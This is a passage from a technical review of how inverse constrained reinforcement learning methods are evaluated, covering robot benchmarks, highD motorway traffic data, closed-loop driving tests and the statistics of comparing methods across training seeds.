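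Suppose the true limit is −3. A method could place it at −2 or −10, or learn a general penalty for moving backwards. If the agent then runs forwards for the whole episode, its violation rate is zero in all three cases. On a grid from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, a limit at −2 has a squared error of 0.10, and a limit at −10 has an error of 0.20, the same as an empty map. VICRL's 0% violation rate on Half-Cheetah is therefore good evidence that it learned to discourage running backwards, but weak evidence that it found the limit.

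A task is a better test of a recovered limit when the best safe policy operates right at the true limit. If a robot earned more reward the further back it stood, its best safe position would be exactly −3. A recovered limit that was too strict would then reduce its reward, and one that was too loose would cause violations. The pendulum task comes closest to this, and all four methods did badly on it.

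A fixed wall cannot test whether a method handles rules that combine several measurements, such as a speed limit that depends on distance, or rules about the order of events. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may need more complicated constraints and present their benchmark as an intermediate step.

### Harder tasks in 2025 and 2026

Papadopoulos and Vouros used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots have to navigate or move objects safely. They recorded 40 human demonstrations per task with a keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, learns to recognise states that resemble the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and limits the value it assigns to those states.

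ICRL and VICRL judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the acceptability of its steps, and SafeQIL was designed partly in response to this. One unfamiliar step can make the entire trajectory look unsafe. Small shortfalls also compound, so if each of 1,000 steps has an acceptability of 0.999, the product is only 0.37.

Each entry below gives the average cost per episode, followed by the reward. The SAC agent has no constraint.

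| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1: reach a goal among obstacles | 49, 27.5 | 63, 21.9 | 34, 5.3 | 0, 11.4 |
| PointCircle2: stay within boundaries | 392, 58.8 | 5, 26.3 | 29, 27.1 | 0, 24.3 |
| CarButton1: press buttons | 299, 19.5 | 35, −14.1 | 70, −3.8 | 0, 14.1 |
| CarPush2: push an object | 245, 1.5 | 56, −9.1 | 57, −0.6 | 0, 7.5 |

VICRL did well only in PointCircle2, whose constraint consists entirely of boundaries and most resembles the walls in the MuJoCo benchmark. In the two car tasks it reduced costs but failed at the task itself, and among obstacles it did not reduce costs. These results suggest that success with a simple boundary does little to predict success with scattered or moving hazards, although four tasks with three seeds each are not much evidence. In CarPush2, even unconstrained SAC earned far less reward than the human, so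 a weak forward learner probably also contributed to the low rewards there.

Papadopoulos and Vouros rank the methods by dividing the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC. This ratio can favor very small improvements. In CarPush2, one version of ICRL cut the cost by 27% and the reward by 23%, for a ratio of 1.16. SafeQIL cut the cost by 77% but scored only 0.54, because its reward fell by 141%. A loss above 100% is possible because SAC's reward was only 1.5. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned the methods to improve this trade-off, using information about the true costs that a real application would not provide.

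When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320 in two of the tasks, most results got worse. They suggest that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions. Subramanian and colleagues had found that more data improved results with a trained demonstrator, whose strategy stays fixed. A benchmark with only trained demonstrators may therefore overstate how much a method would gain from more human data.

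Unlike Papadopoulos and Vouros, Zhang and colleagues recover an explicit constraint, and they also test limits other than walls. In two of their five MuJoCo tasks, they limit forward speed to 0.5 for an ant and 1 for a walker. Faster movement earns more reward, so a good demonstrator should run close to the limit and reveal where it is.

Other tasks in the set limit quantities that don't appear in the reward, such as the movement of the joints. These quantities are related to reward only through how the robot moves, so an agent may have to act differently for many steps before the limit matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulate several steps ahead when they generate examples of behaviour the demonstrator avoided.

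Cho and colleagues use rules about the order of events, which are harder still because a cost based only on the current state and action generally cannot represent them. ICRL, one of their comparison methods, would fail on such a rule even with perfect inference unless the state recorded the relevant history. Their results therefore compare both what the methods can represent and how well they infer constraints.

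Cho and colleagues tested every trained policy on 1,000 episodes, which is unusually thorough. At a true violation rate of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for 100 episodes. More test episodes don't reduce variation between training runs, so the team also used ten training seeds in one task and five in each of the other two.

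## Running the test on recorded highway traffic

Highway tests use recordings of real traffic in two ways. In one, the tester replays the recorded cars as background traffic, chooses a speed or distance limit, and trains an agent to demonstrate it. The tester then knows the true constraint and can count violations. In the other, the recorded human drivers are the demonstrators. Their true constraints are unknown, so the tester needs another way to judge the result.

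### The HighD recordings

Both designs have used highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, hovered a drone beside motorways near Cologne and filmed about 420 metres of road at each of six sites. Their software located every vehicle 25 times a second, with an average error below 3 cm along and across the road. The 60 recordings last 16.5 hours in total and contain about 110,000 vehicles, 23% of them trucks. The drone flew too high for drivers to see easily, so it gave them no reason to drive differently.

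The recordings have limits that matter for constraint inference. The median vehicle is in view for only 13.6 seconds. Krajewski and colleagues flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the data can't show how drivers adjust to rain or darkness. They also found critical manoeuvres in the data, mainly tailgating and risky lane changes, so the drivers are not model demonstrators.

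### Planted limits in real traffic

Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios, each shorter than 1,000 time steps. For every episode, the simulator picks a scenario at random and gives the agent control of one car. The agent receives 76 measurements, such as its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. It must reach a destination without leaving the road, hitting another car or running out of time. One version of the task limits the car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and another requires it to stay at least 20 m from other cars.

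The demonstrator is an agent that Liu and colleagues trained with knowledge of the limit, as in their robot tasks. Human drivers supply only the surrounding traffic. This is easy to miss because Liu and colleagues introduce the task as driving under constraints "learned from human drivers' trajectories", and Subramanian and colleagues, who reuse the same data preparation, also describe the data as human driver trajectories. A low violation rate in this benchmark is evidence that a method coped with an invented limit in realistic surroundings, but not evidence of what human drivers consider safe.

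The traffic is also less realistic than it looks, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes to open a gap, a real driver behind it would brake too, but the replayed car keeps going and may hit the agent. A recorded car may also pull in 15 m ahead of the agent, because the human driver it replaced was further back at that moment. The agent then breaks the 20 m rule through no fault of its own. Some violations and collisions in this benchmark therefore probably come from the replay, and the results of the agent that knows the limit are the best guide to how many.

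### Why the limits are so lenient

A limit of 144 km/h is lenient, and a 20 m gap is very short at motorway speed. Liu and colleagues put the average speed in HighD at about 30 m/s, so a car covers 20 m in two-thirds of a second. At that speed, the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead would mean a gap of 60 m.

With a stricter speed limit of 30 or 35 m/s, even the agent that knew the limit had a high violation rate. The simulator starts the agent at the speed of the recorded car, which in many scenarios was already above 35 m/s. Every such episode counts as a violation, however well the agent drives afterwards. With a stricter minimum distance of 40 or 60 m, the agent that knew the limit often left the road to keep the gap, so it was useless as a demonstrator.

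These were sensible reasons to relax the limits, but the tester could instead keep the stricter speed limit and drop the scenarios that start above it, or count violations only after the agent has had time to slow down. The chosen limits may have a milder version of the same problem if some scenarios start above 40 m/s or with another car closer than 20 m. Such scenarios would never appear in the demonstrations, since Liu and colleagues discard violating runs, but they would still appear in the test. A paper that uses this benchmark should report how many scenarios begin in violation.

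Two-thirds of the HighD recordings show roads with a speed limit, although Liu and colleagues write that the dataset "comes from German highways where there is no speed limit". *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) lists a posted limit of 120 km/h at site 1 and 130 km/h at site 3, and none at the other four sites. Of the 60 recordings, 37 come from site 1 and three from site 3, according to the index in *highD (LevelX)*, a guide to the data from the driving-simulation project Tactics2D.

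The mistake does not affect the benchmark's scores, because the benchmark defines the planted limit as the true constraint. It does matter when learning from the human drivers, because a single speed constraint learned from all 60 recordings would be fitted to a mix of drivers with posted limits of 33 or 36 m/s and drivers with no limit.

### Results with planted limits

The table gives the published averages, each with its standard deviation. The four methods are the same as in the robot tasks.

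| Method | Violations, speed limit | Feasible reward, speed limit | Violations, distance limit | Feasible reward, distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% ± 9 | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19% ± 11 | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
| BC2L | 33% ± 15 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33% ± 15 | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
| MECL | 31% ± 15 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41% ± 17 | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| VICRL | 24% ± 12 | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31% ± 15 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

GACL has the lowest violation rate in both tasks and by far the lowest reward. Liu and colleagues found that its cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods, which they attribute to the penalty GACL adds to the reward. A car that soon drives off the road has little time to speed or get close to other cars, so GACL's low violation rate may reflect bad driving more than a good constraint.

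The other three methods are hard to rank. Liu and colleagues ran only three training seeds here, compared with five in the robot tasks, probably because each run took 10 to 12 hours. In the distance task, VICRL scored 4.6 and MECL scored 2.2. If the standard deviations describe variation between training runs, that gap is only about 0.3 standard errors. They may instead describe variation between test episodes, since they are close to 11 for three different methods, which would make sense if most of the spread came from whether an episode ended well or in a crash. With 50 test episodes for each of three seeds, the gap would then be about 1.9 standard errors, but that calculation ignores variation in training. Under the speed limit, even Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in reward between VICRL and either BC2L or MECL.

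Liu and colleagues also imposed both limits at once, with a demonstrator that obeyed both. Rewards were considerably lower than in the single-limit tasks, while violation rates stayed about the same. Some loss of reward is unavoidable because a second limit rules out more ways of driving, and the drop in the informed agent's reward would show how much. The steady violation rates don't establish that a method learned two separate rules, since a general preference for cautious driving could also produce them. A more direct test would check whether the learned cost is high both for a fast car with plenty of space and for a slow car close behind another, as it should be if the method has learned both rules.

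The most worrying result Liu and colleagues report is that none of the methods could reliably prevent collisions, especially in the distance task. A car that always stayed 20 m from every other vehicle could not hit one, so either the methods had not learned the distance rule well or their policies could not follow it in replayed traffic. Because a policy can have an acceptable violation rate and still drive dangerously, a driving test should report collisions alongside violations of the planted limit, as Liu and colleagues do.

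In 2024, Subramanian and colleagues ran their confidence-based method on the same two tasks at a confidence level of 70%. They report fewer violations and higher rewards than with the other methods. The limits were again the planted ones, so the result shows progress on this benchmark but not whether the method can recover the constraints human drivers follow.

### Learning from the drivers themselves

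Gaurav and colleagues used human demonstrations from one HighD scenario, taking about 100 trajectories of vehicles that drove from one end of the road to the other. In their simulator, the agent has to make the same trip without a collision, and it controls only its acceleration. The constraint network's inputs are the car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance from the car in front.

Without a known true constraint, the researchers could not calculate constraint mean squared error. Instead, they mapped the recovered cost by speed and distance, marked the combinations that the human drivers had visited, and judged the maps by eye. All three methods learned that faster cars need more space. At 20 m/s, the required gap was roughly 60 to 80 m for every method. Near 40 m/s, it was 125 to 150 m for the researchers' own method and 160 to 180 m for GAIL-Constraint and ICRL. At these speeds, the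 gaps equal 3 to 4.5 seconds of driving.

They prefer their own map because fewer of the human drivers' states fall in its high-cost region and because, unlike the other two maps, it doesn't assign a high cost to very large gaps. Both reasons are fair, since a constraint should allow most of what the demonstrators did, and a rule that forbids a driver from being too far behind another car makes little sense.

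The size of the gap is harder to accept as a human constraint. It is well above the recommended two seconds, and many drivers in HighD keep much smaller gaps. Kruber and colleagues note that the most common gap is about 1 second when a car cuts in ahead of another. Measuring from centre to centre explains little of the difference, since it adds roughly one car length, or about a quarter of a second at 20 m/s.

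### What else could produce a three-second gap

Traffic density alone could produce this pattern. If $q$ vehicles pass along a lane each hour, they are on average $3600/q$ seconds apart, whatever rule their drivers follow. At speed $v$, the average distance between them is

$$\bar g = \frac{3600\,v}{q}.$$

The distance therefore grows in proportion to speed even if no driver thinks about a safe gap. According to Kruber and colleagues, HighD's sites 2 and 5 have two lanes in each direction and the others have three. Tactics2D assigns 13 of the 60 recordings to sites 2 and 5. If the recordings are about equally long, roughly 1,200 vehicles pass per lane per hour across HighD as a whole, or one every 3 seconds. Cars at 20 m/s would then be 60 m apart on average, and cars at 40 m/s would be 120 m apart. These are almost exactly the distances at which the recovered constraint begins.

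This does not prove that the methods merely recovered the density of the traffic, because the road in the chosen scenario may have been busier or quieter than average. A researcher could easily check by repeating the inference on recordings with different flows. Kruber and colleagues found a correlation of −0.94 between traffic flow and the average of each vehicle's shortest time gap. If the recovered gap also shrinks as flow rises, density is a likely explanation.

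Even that test would leave some doubt, because drivers may really accept smaller gaps in dense traffic. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of a motorway merge, where cars can safely be closer together when traffic is slow and crowded and the weather is good. A constraint that depends on traffic density would change from one recording to the next, just as a side effect of density would. Looking at the smallest gaps that drivers accept, as well as the average, would help. If hardly anyone goes below 1 second in either light or heavy traffic, that is much better evidence of a limit than an average that changes with traffic flow.

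Habit is another possible explanation. Some drivers leave a three-second gap because they always have, and would not mind two. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, when demonstrators behave suboptimally, their method will learn a constraint that makes the demonstrations optimal. A habit that slows drivers slightly would then appear in the map as a prohibition.

The assumed reward may also be incomplete, because drivers care about comfort, fuel and fines as well as progress. If the reward leaves out comfort, a driver who hangs back because close following is stressful will seem to be obeying a constraint. A preference and a limit can look identical in 14 seconds of motorway driving. They differ when the stakes change, because a driver in a hurry will give up some comfort but should still respect a safety limit. CoCoRL doesn't need a known reward, but its driving test used a simple simulator,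 not recorded traffic.

The simulated agent controls only its acceleration, so when it comes up behind a slow truck, it has to slow down or close the gap. A human driver can change lanes while still well back and never get close to the truck. The method may also, therefore, infer a following-distance rule from the gap the human left, when the human was about to overtake.

### Lane changes

Gaurav and colleagues ran a second test with human data from ExiD, another dataset of German motorway traffic. They took about 1,000 trajectories in which a car makes a single lane change and the target lane is empty. The state is the signed distance to the centre of the target lane, and the action is the car's sideways speed. Their method learned that a car far from the target lane must move towards it. At 10 m, for example, the car had to approach at 1 m/s or more, while at 2.5 m it could move in either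 direction. GAIL-Constraint produced a diffuse constraint map that ruled out many of the human actions, and ICRL found no sensible constraint.

The recovered map is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the method found a constraint. The researchers selected cars that changed lanes, so nearly all of them were bound to move towards the target lane. A driver who wants to be in the left lane has no reason to steer right, even if doing so is legal. The reward for completing the lane change can therefore explain most of the behaviour attributed to a constraint. A better test would use something that drivers want to do but hold back from, such as moving into a lane when another car is close behind. Selecting cars that changed lanes removed those cases.

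### Checking the result against held-out drivers

A tester can still check some things without knowing the true constraint. The simplest is whether the recovered constraint allows the behaviour of human drivers whom the method has never seen. Let $H$ be a set of held-out human states and actions, and let $\tau$ be the cost above which the tester treats something as forbidden. The share flagged as forbidden is

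$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat c(x)>\tau\big].$$

Gaurav and colleagues make this comparison visually, but they use the demonstrations themselves and give no percentage. Drivers who are not in the demonstrations would be a stronger test, because a method can learn to allow exactly the states it was shown. The three-second gap would probably fail on HighD as a whole. The average gap there is about 3 seconds, and a few very long gaps raise that average, so more than half of the vehicles probably follow more closely than the constraint permits.

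The tester should hold out whole vehicles, and preferably whole recordings. Each car's position is recorded 25 times a second, so neighbouring time steps are almost identical, and a random split of time steps would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

A low share of flagged human states is not enough, since a constraint that allows everything flags none. The tester should also calculate the share for an agent trained on the reward alone. If the constraint flags 5% of human states and 60% of that agent's states, it captures a real difference between them, although density, habit or a missing part of the reward could still be the cause. The best share for humans may also be above zero, because HighD contains tailgating, which a good safety constraint ought to flag.

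### Checking the result against traffic rules

Drivers often break the law, so agreement with the law is an unreliable test of a recovered constraint. *Speed Limit* (He, Nanni and colleagues, 2023) measured speeding on one road segment in each of five countries. In free-flowing traffic, more than 80% of drivers exceeded the posted limit on the segments in Italy, Japan and the United States, compared with about 10% on the Chinese segment. On the Italian segment, 45% were more than 30 km/h over. The study covers few roads, and the Italian limit was unusually low for a road of that type, so these percentages may not hold for whole countries. They do show that a method could correctly recover the limit drivers follow and still disagree widely with the posted one, as it would on the Italian segment.

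HighD allows a more informative comparison because it includes roads with and without a speed limit. A researcher could run the inference separately on site 1, which has a limit of 120 km/h, and on the unrestricted sites. If drivers treat the sign as a constraint, the method should find a speed constraint at site 1 and either none or a much higher one elsewhere. It may not find this difference, because Tactics2D's analysis found that vehicles of the same type have similar speed distributions across the sites, which suggests that the signs have only a modest effect on how people drive. The analysis also found clear differences between cars and trucks, so a method that pools them may infer a speed limit that only truck drivers observe.

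### Closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the learned system drives, and each of its decisions affects the situation it faces next. The tester can then count crashes and completed trips without knowing what constraint the human drivers obeyed.

Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, tested a planner this way on two datasets. InD contains drone recordings of German intersections without traffic lights, and TrafficJams covers stop-and-go motorway traffic. At each moment the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories and scores them by their resemblance to human driving. The new version also gives each trajectory $\tau$ a constraint value $c(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. Here 1 means acceptable, the reverse of the usual convention. If $r(\tau)$ is the learned score,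 the planner selects a trajectory with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{c(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_i c(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}}.$$

Much of the constraint comes from the researchers, although the paper's title describes learning constraints from expert trajectories. They label a candidate 0 if it leads to a collision, leaves the road, or keeps the car stationary for too long while a safe way forward exists. The last rule doesn't penalize cars waiting in a jam or at a red light. They label the candidate closest to what the human did 1 and leave all other acceptable candidates unlabeled. The network therefore learns to predict violations of three rules that the researchers wrote. A clear advantage over most inference methods is that this training never teaches the network that a safe but unusual trajectory is wrong.

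The results are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset and constraints | Trips completed without a collision | Trips with a collision | Metres between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InD, none | 60.3% | 29.6% | 194 |
| InD, collision only | 67.0% | 22.9% | 256 |
| InD, all three | 69.2% | 24.6% | 252 |
| TrafficJams, none | 61.7% | 36.9% | 860 |
| TrafficJams, collision only | 68.6% | 30.5% | 1,052 |
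| TrafficJams, all three | 67.8% | 27.1% | 1,187 |

The collision constraint improved every measure on both datasets, and adding the constraint against leaving the road reduced road departures from at most 0.4% to zero. Compared with the collision constraint alone, using all three constraints raised the collision rate on InD but lowered it on TrafficJams. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues give no standard deviations, so differences of one or two points may be noise. Even the best versions crashed in about a quarter of the trips.

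These gains are good evidence that a planner drives better when it learns to recognise collisions. They don't show that it recovered a human constraint, and the study was not designed to test that. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues compare the planner only with its own unconstrained version, explaining that existing inference methods need a simulator that faithfully reproduces the recorded traffic, which they did not have. Because they wrote the rules themselves, they could have scored the constraint network directly by checking how often it identifies rule-breaking trajectories in new scenes. They report only driving measures, which also depend on the quality of the candidates and the learned score.

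### Trying new sites

A constraint that merely describes one stretch of road should fail on another. *DRIVE* (2025) trains on intersections (InD) and tests on InD, motorways (HighD) and roundabouts (RounD). The move to motorways is demanding because a car waiting to turn and a car travelling at 120 km/h need very different gaps. A fixed distance learned at an intersection would be far too short on a motorway, but a rule expressed in seconds might carry over.

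When the true constraint is unknown, a good score at a new site is ambiguous. A very loose constraint will flag few drivers anywhere, and a skilled planner may avoid crashes even with a poor constraint. The comparison with a reward-only agent therefore has to be repeated at each new site. Choosing sites that differ in one respect at a time also helps. Two HighD sites with the same number of lanes and similar traffic, but different speed limits, would show whether a method responds to the limit. Two recordings from the same site at different times of day would show how much the recovered gap depends on traffic. If a three-second rule flags 10% of drivers in the quiet recording and 60% in the busy one, the rule mostly measures traffic density.

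## Checking that a better score comes from better constraint inference

A policy's violation rate and feasible reward depend on the recovered constraint, the forward learner, the tuning and chance, so a new method can beat an old one without inferring the constraint any better. Hugessen and colleagues provide a useful case because they proved that two families of methods solve the same problem and then found that one scored higher.

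### Absorbing the multiplier into the constraint

Many methods solve three nested problems. The outermost chooses a constraint $c$ from a class $\mathcal F$, the next chooses a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and the innermost trains a policy. Kim and colleagues had written this as a game:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

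The learner searches for the policy whose reward minus costs exceeds the demonstrator's by the largest margin. The method chooses the penalty that makes this largest margin as small as possible.

The theorem of Hugessen and colleagues applies when $\mathcal F$ is a convex cone, which here means that $\mathcal F$ contains every non-negative multiple of each constraint in it. The multiplier is then redundant. To see why, let $G(c)$ be the value of the inner minimum when $\lambda=1$, so that the full problem is to maximise $G(\lambda c)$ over both $c$ and $\lambda$.

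1. Setting $\lambda=1$ is always an option, so the three-level maximum is at least $\max_{c} G(c)$.
2. For any $c$ and $\lambda$, the product $\lambda c$ is itself in $\mathcal F$, so $G(\lambda c)$ can't exceed $\max_{c} G(c)$.

The two maxima are therefore equal. The remaining problem is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, where the reward to infer is $r-c$ and $r is already known. The second half of the theorem covers functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. A minimax result shows that the order in which the method and the learner choose doesn't matter for these functions, so a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm reaches the same value.

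A network whose output stays between 0 and 1 doesn't meet the condition, because doubling a cost of 0.8 takes it out of range. A method that uses one still needs its multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues use a network with no upper limit on its output, although their simplest version clips costs at 20, which technically breaks the condition.

The theorem doesn't show that either approach finds the true constraint. If $\mathcal F$ includes the reward function, as the second half of the theorem assumes, then $c=r$ is a perfect solution because it makes $r-c$ zero everywhere, so every policy is equally good and the learner can't outperform the demonstrator. Like the reward cap in the convergence proof of Gaurav and colleagues, this constraint contains no information about what the demonstrator avoided.

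The theorem does help interpret scores. If both approaches can use the same penalties and reach the same best value, a gap between their results must come from how they are trained, including which of many equally good constraints training happens to reach.

### The re-run on five robot tasks

Hugessen and colleagues tested two versions of their simpler approach. IRL-Base is the plain version with clipped costs. IRL-Plus makes three changes:

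- It replaces clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the demonstrator's recorded steps.
- It uses separate critics, the networks that predict future totals, for reward and for cost.
- It periodically resets the last layer of the cost critic, so that the critic can keep up as the constraint changes.

They used Liu and colleagues' five MuJoCo tasks and demonstrations, with five seeds and 5 million environment steps per run. For comparison, they ran MECL and GACL with the published code and settings. Each run's score was its average over the last 50 test episodes, with feasible reward divided by the demonstrator's return.

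They then pooled the scores from all five tasks and reported the mean, the median, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, ranked by score. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score. They calculated a 95% interval for each summary by bootstrapping, which means resampling the runs with replacement many times and recording how much the summary varies.

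IRL-Plus did significantly better than MECL on all four summaries of feasible reward and on three of the four for violation rate. It also beat GACL on every summary except the median. IRL-Base had fewer violations than MECL on three of four summaries, but its feasible reward did not differ significantly from GACL's.

The results for individual tasks were weaker. In three of the five tasks, at least one of the five variants had a feasible-reward interval that didn't overlap MECL's, with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the intervals overlapped. With five variants to choose from, some of these successes could be luck.

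Hugessen and colleagues also used the Half-Cheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of demonstrations break the rule. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had interquartile mean violation rates near zero. But with five seeds, the interquartile mean discards the best and worst runs, so it would be zero even if one of the five runs broke the rule in every episode.

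### The forward learner changed too

IRL-Plus trains its policies with SAC, which reuses stored experience, while MECL and GACL use PPO, which learns only from recent experience. Comparing IRL-Plus with either method therefore changes both the inference method and the forward learner.

| | Trained with PPO | Trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint with a multiplier | MECL | Six settings, none consistently good |
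| Learned penalty | GACL | IRL-Base and IRL-Plus |

GACL doesn't properly fill the bottom-left cell, because it learns a different kind of penalty. The missing experiment is IRL-Plus with PPO.

Hugessen and colleagues tried to fill the top-right cell by building a SAC version of the older method. They tested six combinations of learning rates for the constraint and the multiplier, each for 3 million steps. No combination performed well in all five tasks, and they had "considerable difficulty" reproducing the published results. Adding SAC didn't improve the older method, which suggests that SAC alone does not explain the advantage of IRL-Plus. But the SAC version may have needed other adjustments. Kim and colleagues got a similar algorithm to work by alternating it with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy directly to copy the demonstrator's actions.

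Hugessen and colleagues say that their approach's results varied substantially within each task, and that they can't conclude it is better in all cases.

Their comparison of variants is cleaner because it uses SAC throughout. Replacing clipping with the squared-cost penalty gave the largest gain. It significantly improved three of the four summaries of feasible reward, with a small, non-significant rise in violations. Separate critics and resets helped a little together, but neither helped alone. Both affect how the policy learns, not the loss that shapes the constraint, so any gain from them comes from the forward learner. Even the gain from the squared-cost penalty can't be attributed entirely to better inference, because the clipped version also rescaled the rewards used to train the policy.

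Hugessen and colleagues report only feasible reward and violation rate. Their results are good evidence that a simpler training scheme can produce policies at least as good as the older scheme's, but they don't show whether IRL-Plus located the planted limits more accurately or just produced better-trained robots. A direct measure of constraint error would have helped distinguish the two.

### Unequal tuning and training time

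Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most. Gaurav and colleagues tried three values for their method's penalty weight and, in some tasks, two budgets. For ICRL, they mostly kept the published settings and adjusted a few to match their own method. They used these settings in all four of their grid and CartPole tasks, although the settings worked at least moderately well in only two.

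Training time also differed. According to the published settings, Gaurav and colleagues' method could take up to 5 million steps in the grid worlds and 12 million in CartPole, compared with 2 million for each baseline. On the two robots, GAIL-Constraint instead had 3.5 times as many steps as their method. They acknowledge that their method needs many more steps overall, and they kept each of its training rounds no longer than a baseline's full run. The longer training may still partly explain the constraint errors in the grid and CartPole tasks.

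A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of settings to try and the same number of environment steps. The tester should also choose the settings without looking at violations of the true constraint.

### Why the training seed is the right unit

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce a safe policy and an unsafe one. Test episodes from the same policy all depend on the same training run, so they are not independent evidence about the method.

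Suppose a tester trains $K$ policies and runs each for $M$ episodes. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between policies and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ the variance between episodes of one policy, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{KM}.$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If two of five policies break the rule in every episode and three never do, the violation rate is 40% with a standard error of about 24 percentage points. Treating 100 episodes from each policy as 500 independent observations would give a standard error of 2 points.

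Liu and colleagues average p-values from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Each test covers 100 episodes and checks whether the paired differences tend to be in one direction.

Their Half-Cheetah result shows how misleading this can be. MECL had a violation rate of 40% and VICRL had 0%, with an average p-value of $1.52\times10^{-23}$. That is the smallest p-value the test can give for 100 pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, and it requires all 100 pairs to differ in the same direction. The average can be this small only if every p-value in it is, so MECL must have broken the rule in every episode of every seed included in the average. Since the overall rate was 40%, most likely two of the five training runs always broke the rule and the other three never did, so there were no differences to test in those three.

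If so, MECL failed in two runs out of five and VICRL in none out of five. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.44. The tiny published p-value shows that two MECL policies were unsafe, but it gives almost no evidence about whether MECL fails more often than VICRL.

Averaging p-values also discards the direction of each difference. If one method scored clearly higher in three seeds and clearly lower in two, the average p-value would still be close to zero.

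Significance tests that compare methods across seeds need enough seeds. With five seeds per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a rank test on two independent groups is about 0.008. With three, as in the highway tasks, it is 0.1, so even a perfect separation between two methods would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

The bootstrapped intervals of Hugessen and colleagues are a clear improvement because they treat the training run as the unit of analysis, but the interquartile mean is a risky summary for safety. With 25 pooled runs, it drops the six highest and six lowest. If six runs broke the rule in every episode and the rest never did, the interquartile mean would be zero, while the ordinary mean would be 24%. A safety evaluation should also report the mean and the worst run, or plot every run.

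### Testing frozen constraints with one common learner

The tester can separate inference from policy training by fixing each recovered constraint and starting the policy training again:

1. Run every inference method with at least five seeds. Save the final constraint from each run and discard the policy.
2. Choose one forward learner and tune it using only the true constraint.
3. Train new policies from scratch under each saved constraint, with the same number of steps and several seeds per constraint.
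4. Train the same learner with the true constraint and with no constraint. Also train a plain imitation policy on the demonstrations.
5. Report the violation rate, reward and constraint error for every run.

Starting from scratch matters because the policy from the original loop has trained under a series of constraints, so it may behave well even if the last one is poor. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, little in the method keeps costs high in places that neither visits, so the final network may have lost part of what earlier versions had learned.

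Training policies with several seeds per constraint shows where the variation comes from. If policies trained under the same constraint differ as much as policies trained under different ones, the forward learner causes most of the variation.

The tester also has to freeze a budget, which a penalty from inverse reinforcement learning doesn't include. A reasonable choice is the demonstrator's average cost under the recovered constraint, because it requires only the demonstrations and scales with the constraint.

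The reference policies put the result on a meaningful scale. If $V$ is the violation rate, the share of the possible improvement that a recovered constraint delivers is

$$\frac{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{recovered}}}{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the violation rate is 80% with no constraint, 10% with the true constraint and 24% with the recovered one, the recovered constraint achieves 0.8 of the true constraint's reduction in violations. An overly strict constraint can score above 1, so the tester should also compare rewards. Imitation is a useful reference because it needs no constraint. If the imitation policy is as safe as the policy trained with the recovered constraint and earns as much reward, there is no reason to infer a constraint for that task.

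Zhang and colleagues come close to this procedure in their 2026 maze tests. They convert each recovered constraint into a map of allowed cells, then give every map to the same route planner and controller. Here are their results for the Zigzag maze, where ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from fixed data:

| Source of the policy | Starts that reached the goal, out of 20 | Time steps in violation |
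|---|---|---|
| True constraint | 20.0 | 6.0% |
| Their recovered constraint | 18.7 | 9.3% |
| ICSDICE's recovered constraint | 17.3 | 20.9% |
| Plain imitation | 7.0 | 8.6% |

Even with the true map, the robot spends 6% of its time in violation because the controller cuts corners. The new constraint adds about 3 percentage points to that rate and ICSDICE's adds about 15. Comparing these increases is much clearer than comparing the raw rates. Imitation has slightly fewer violations than either but usually fails to reach the goal. Zhang and colleagues don't include a planner with no constraint, so we can't tell what share of the possible improvement each constraint achieves.

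In their five MuJoCo tasks, they train the same offline learner under each recovered constraint, with ten seeds. They also test imitation, but not a policy trained under the true constraint or an unconstrained policy. On Half-Cheetah, their method's policies were in violation for an average of 54 steps out of 1,000. Without a policy trained under the true constraint, a reader can't tell how many of those violations come from the learner rather than the recovered constraint.

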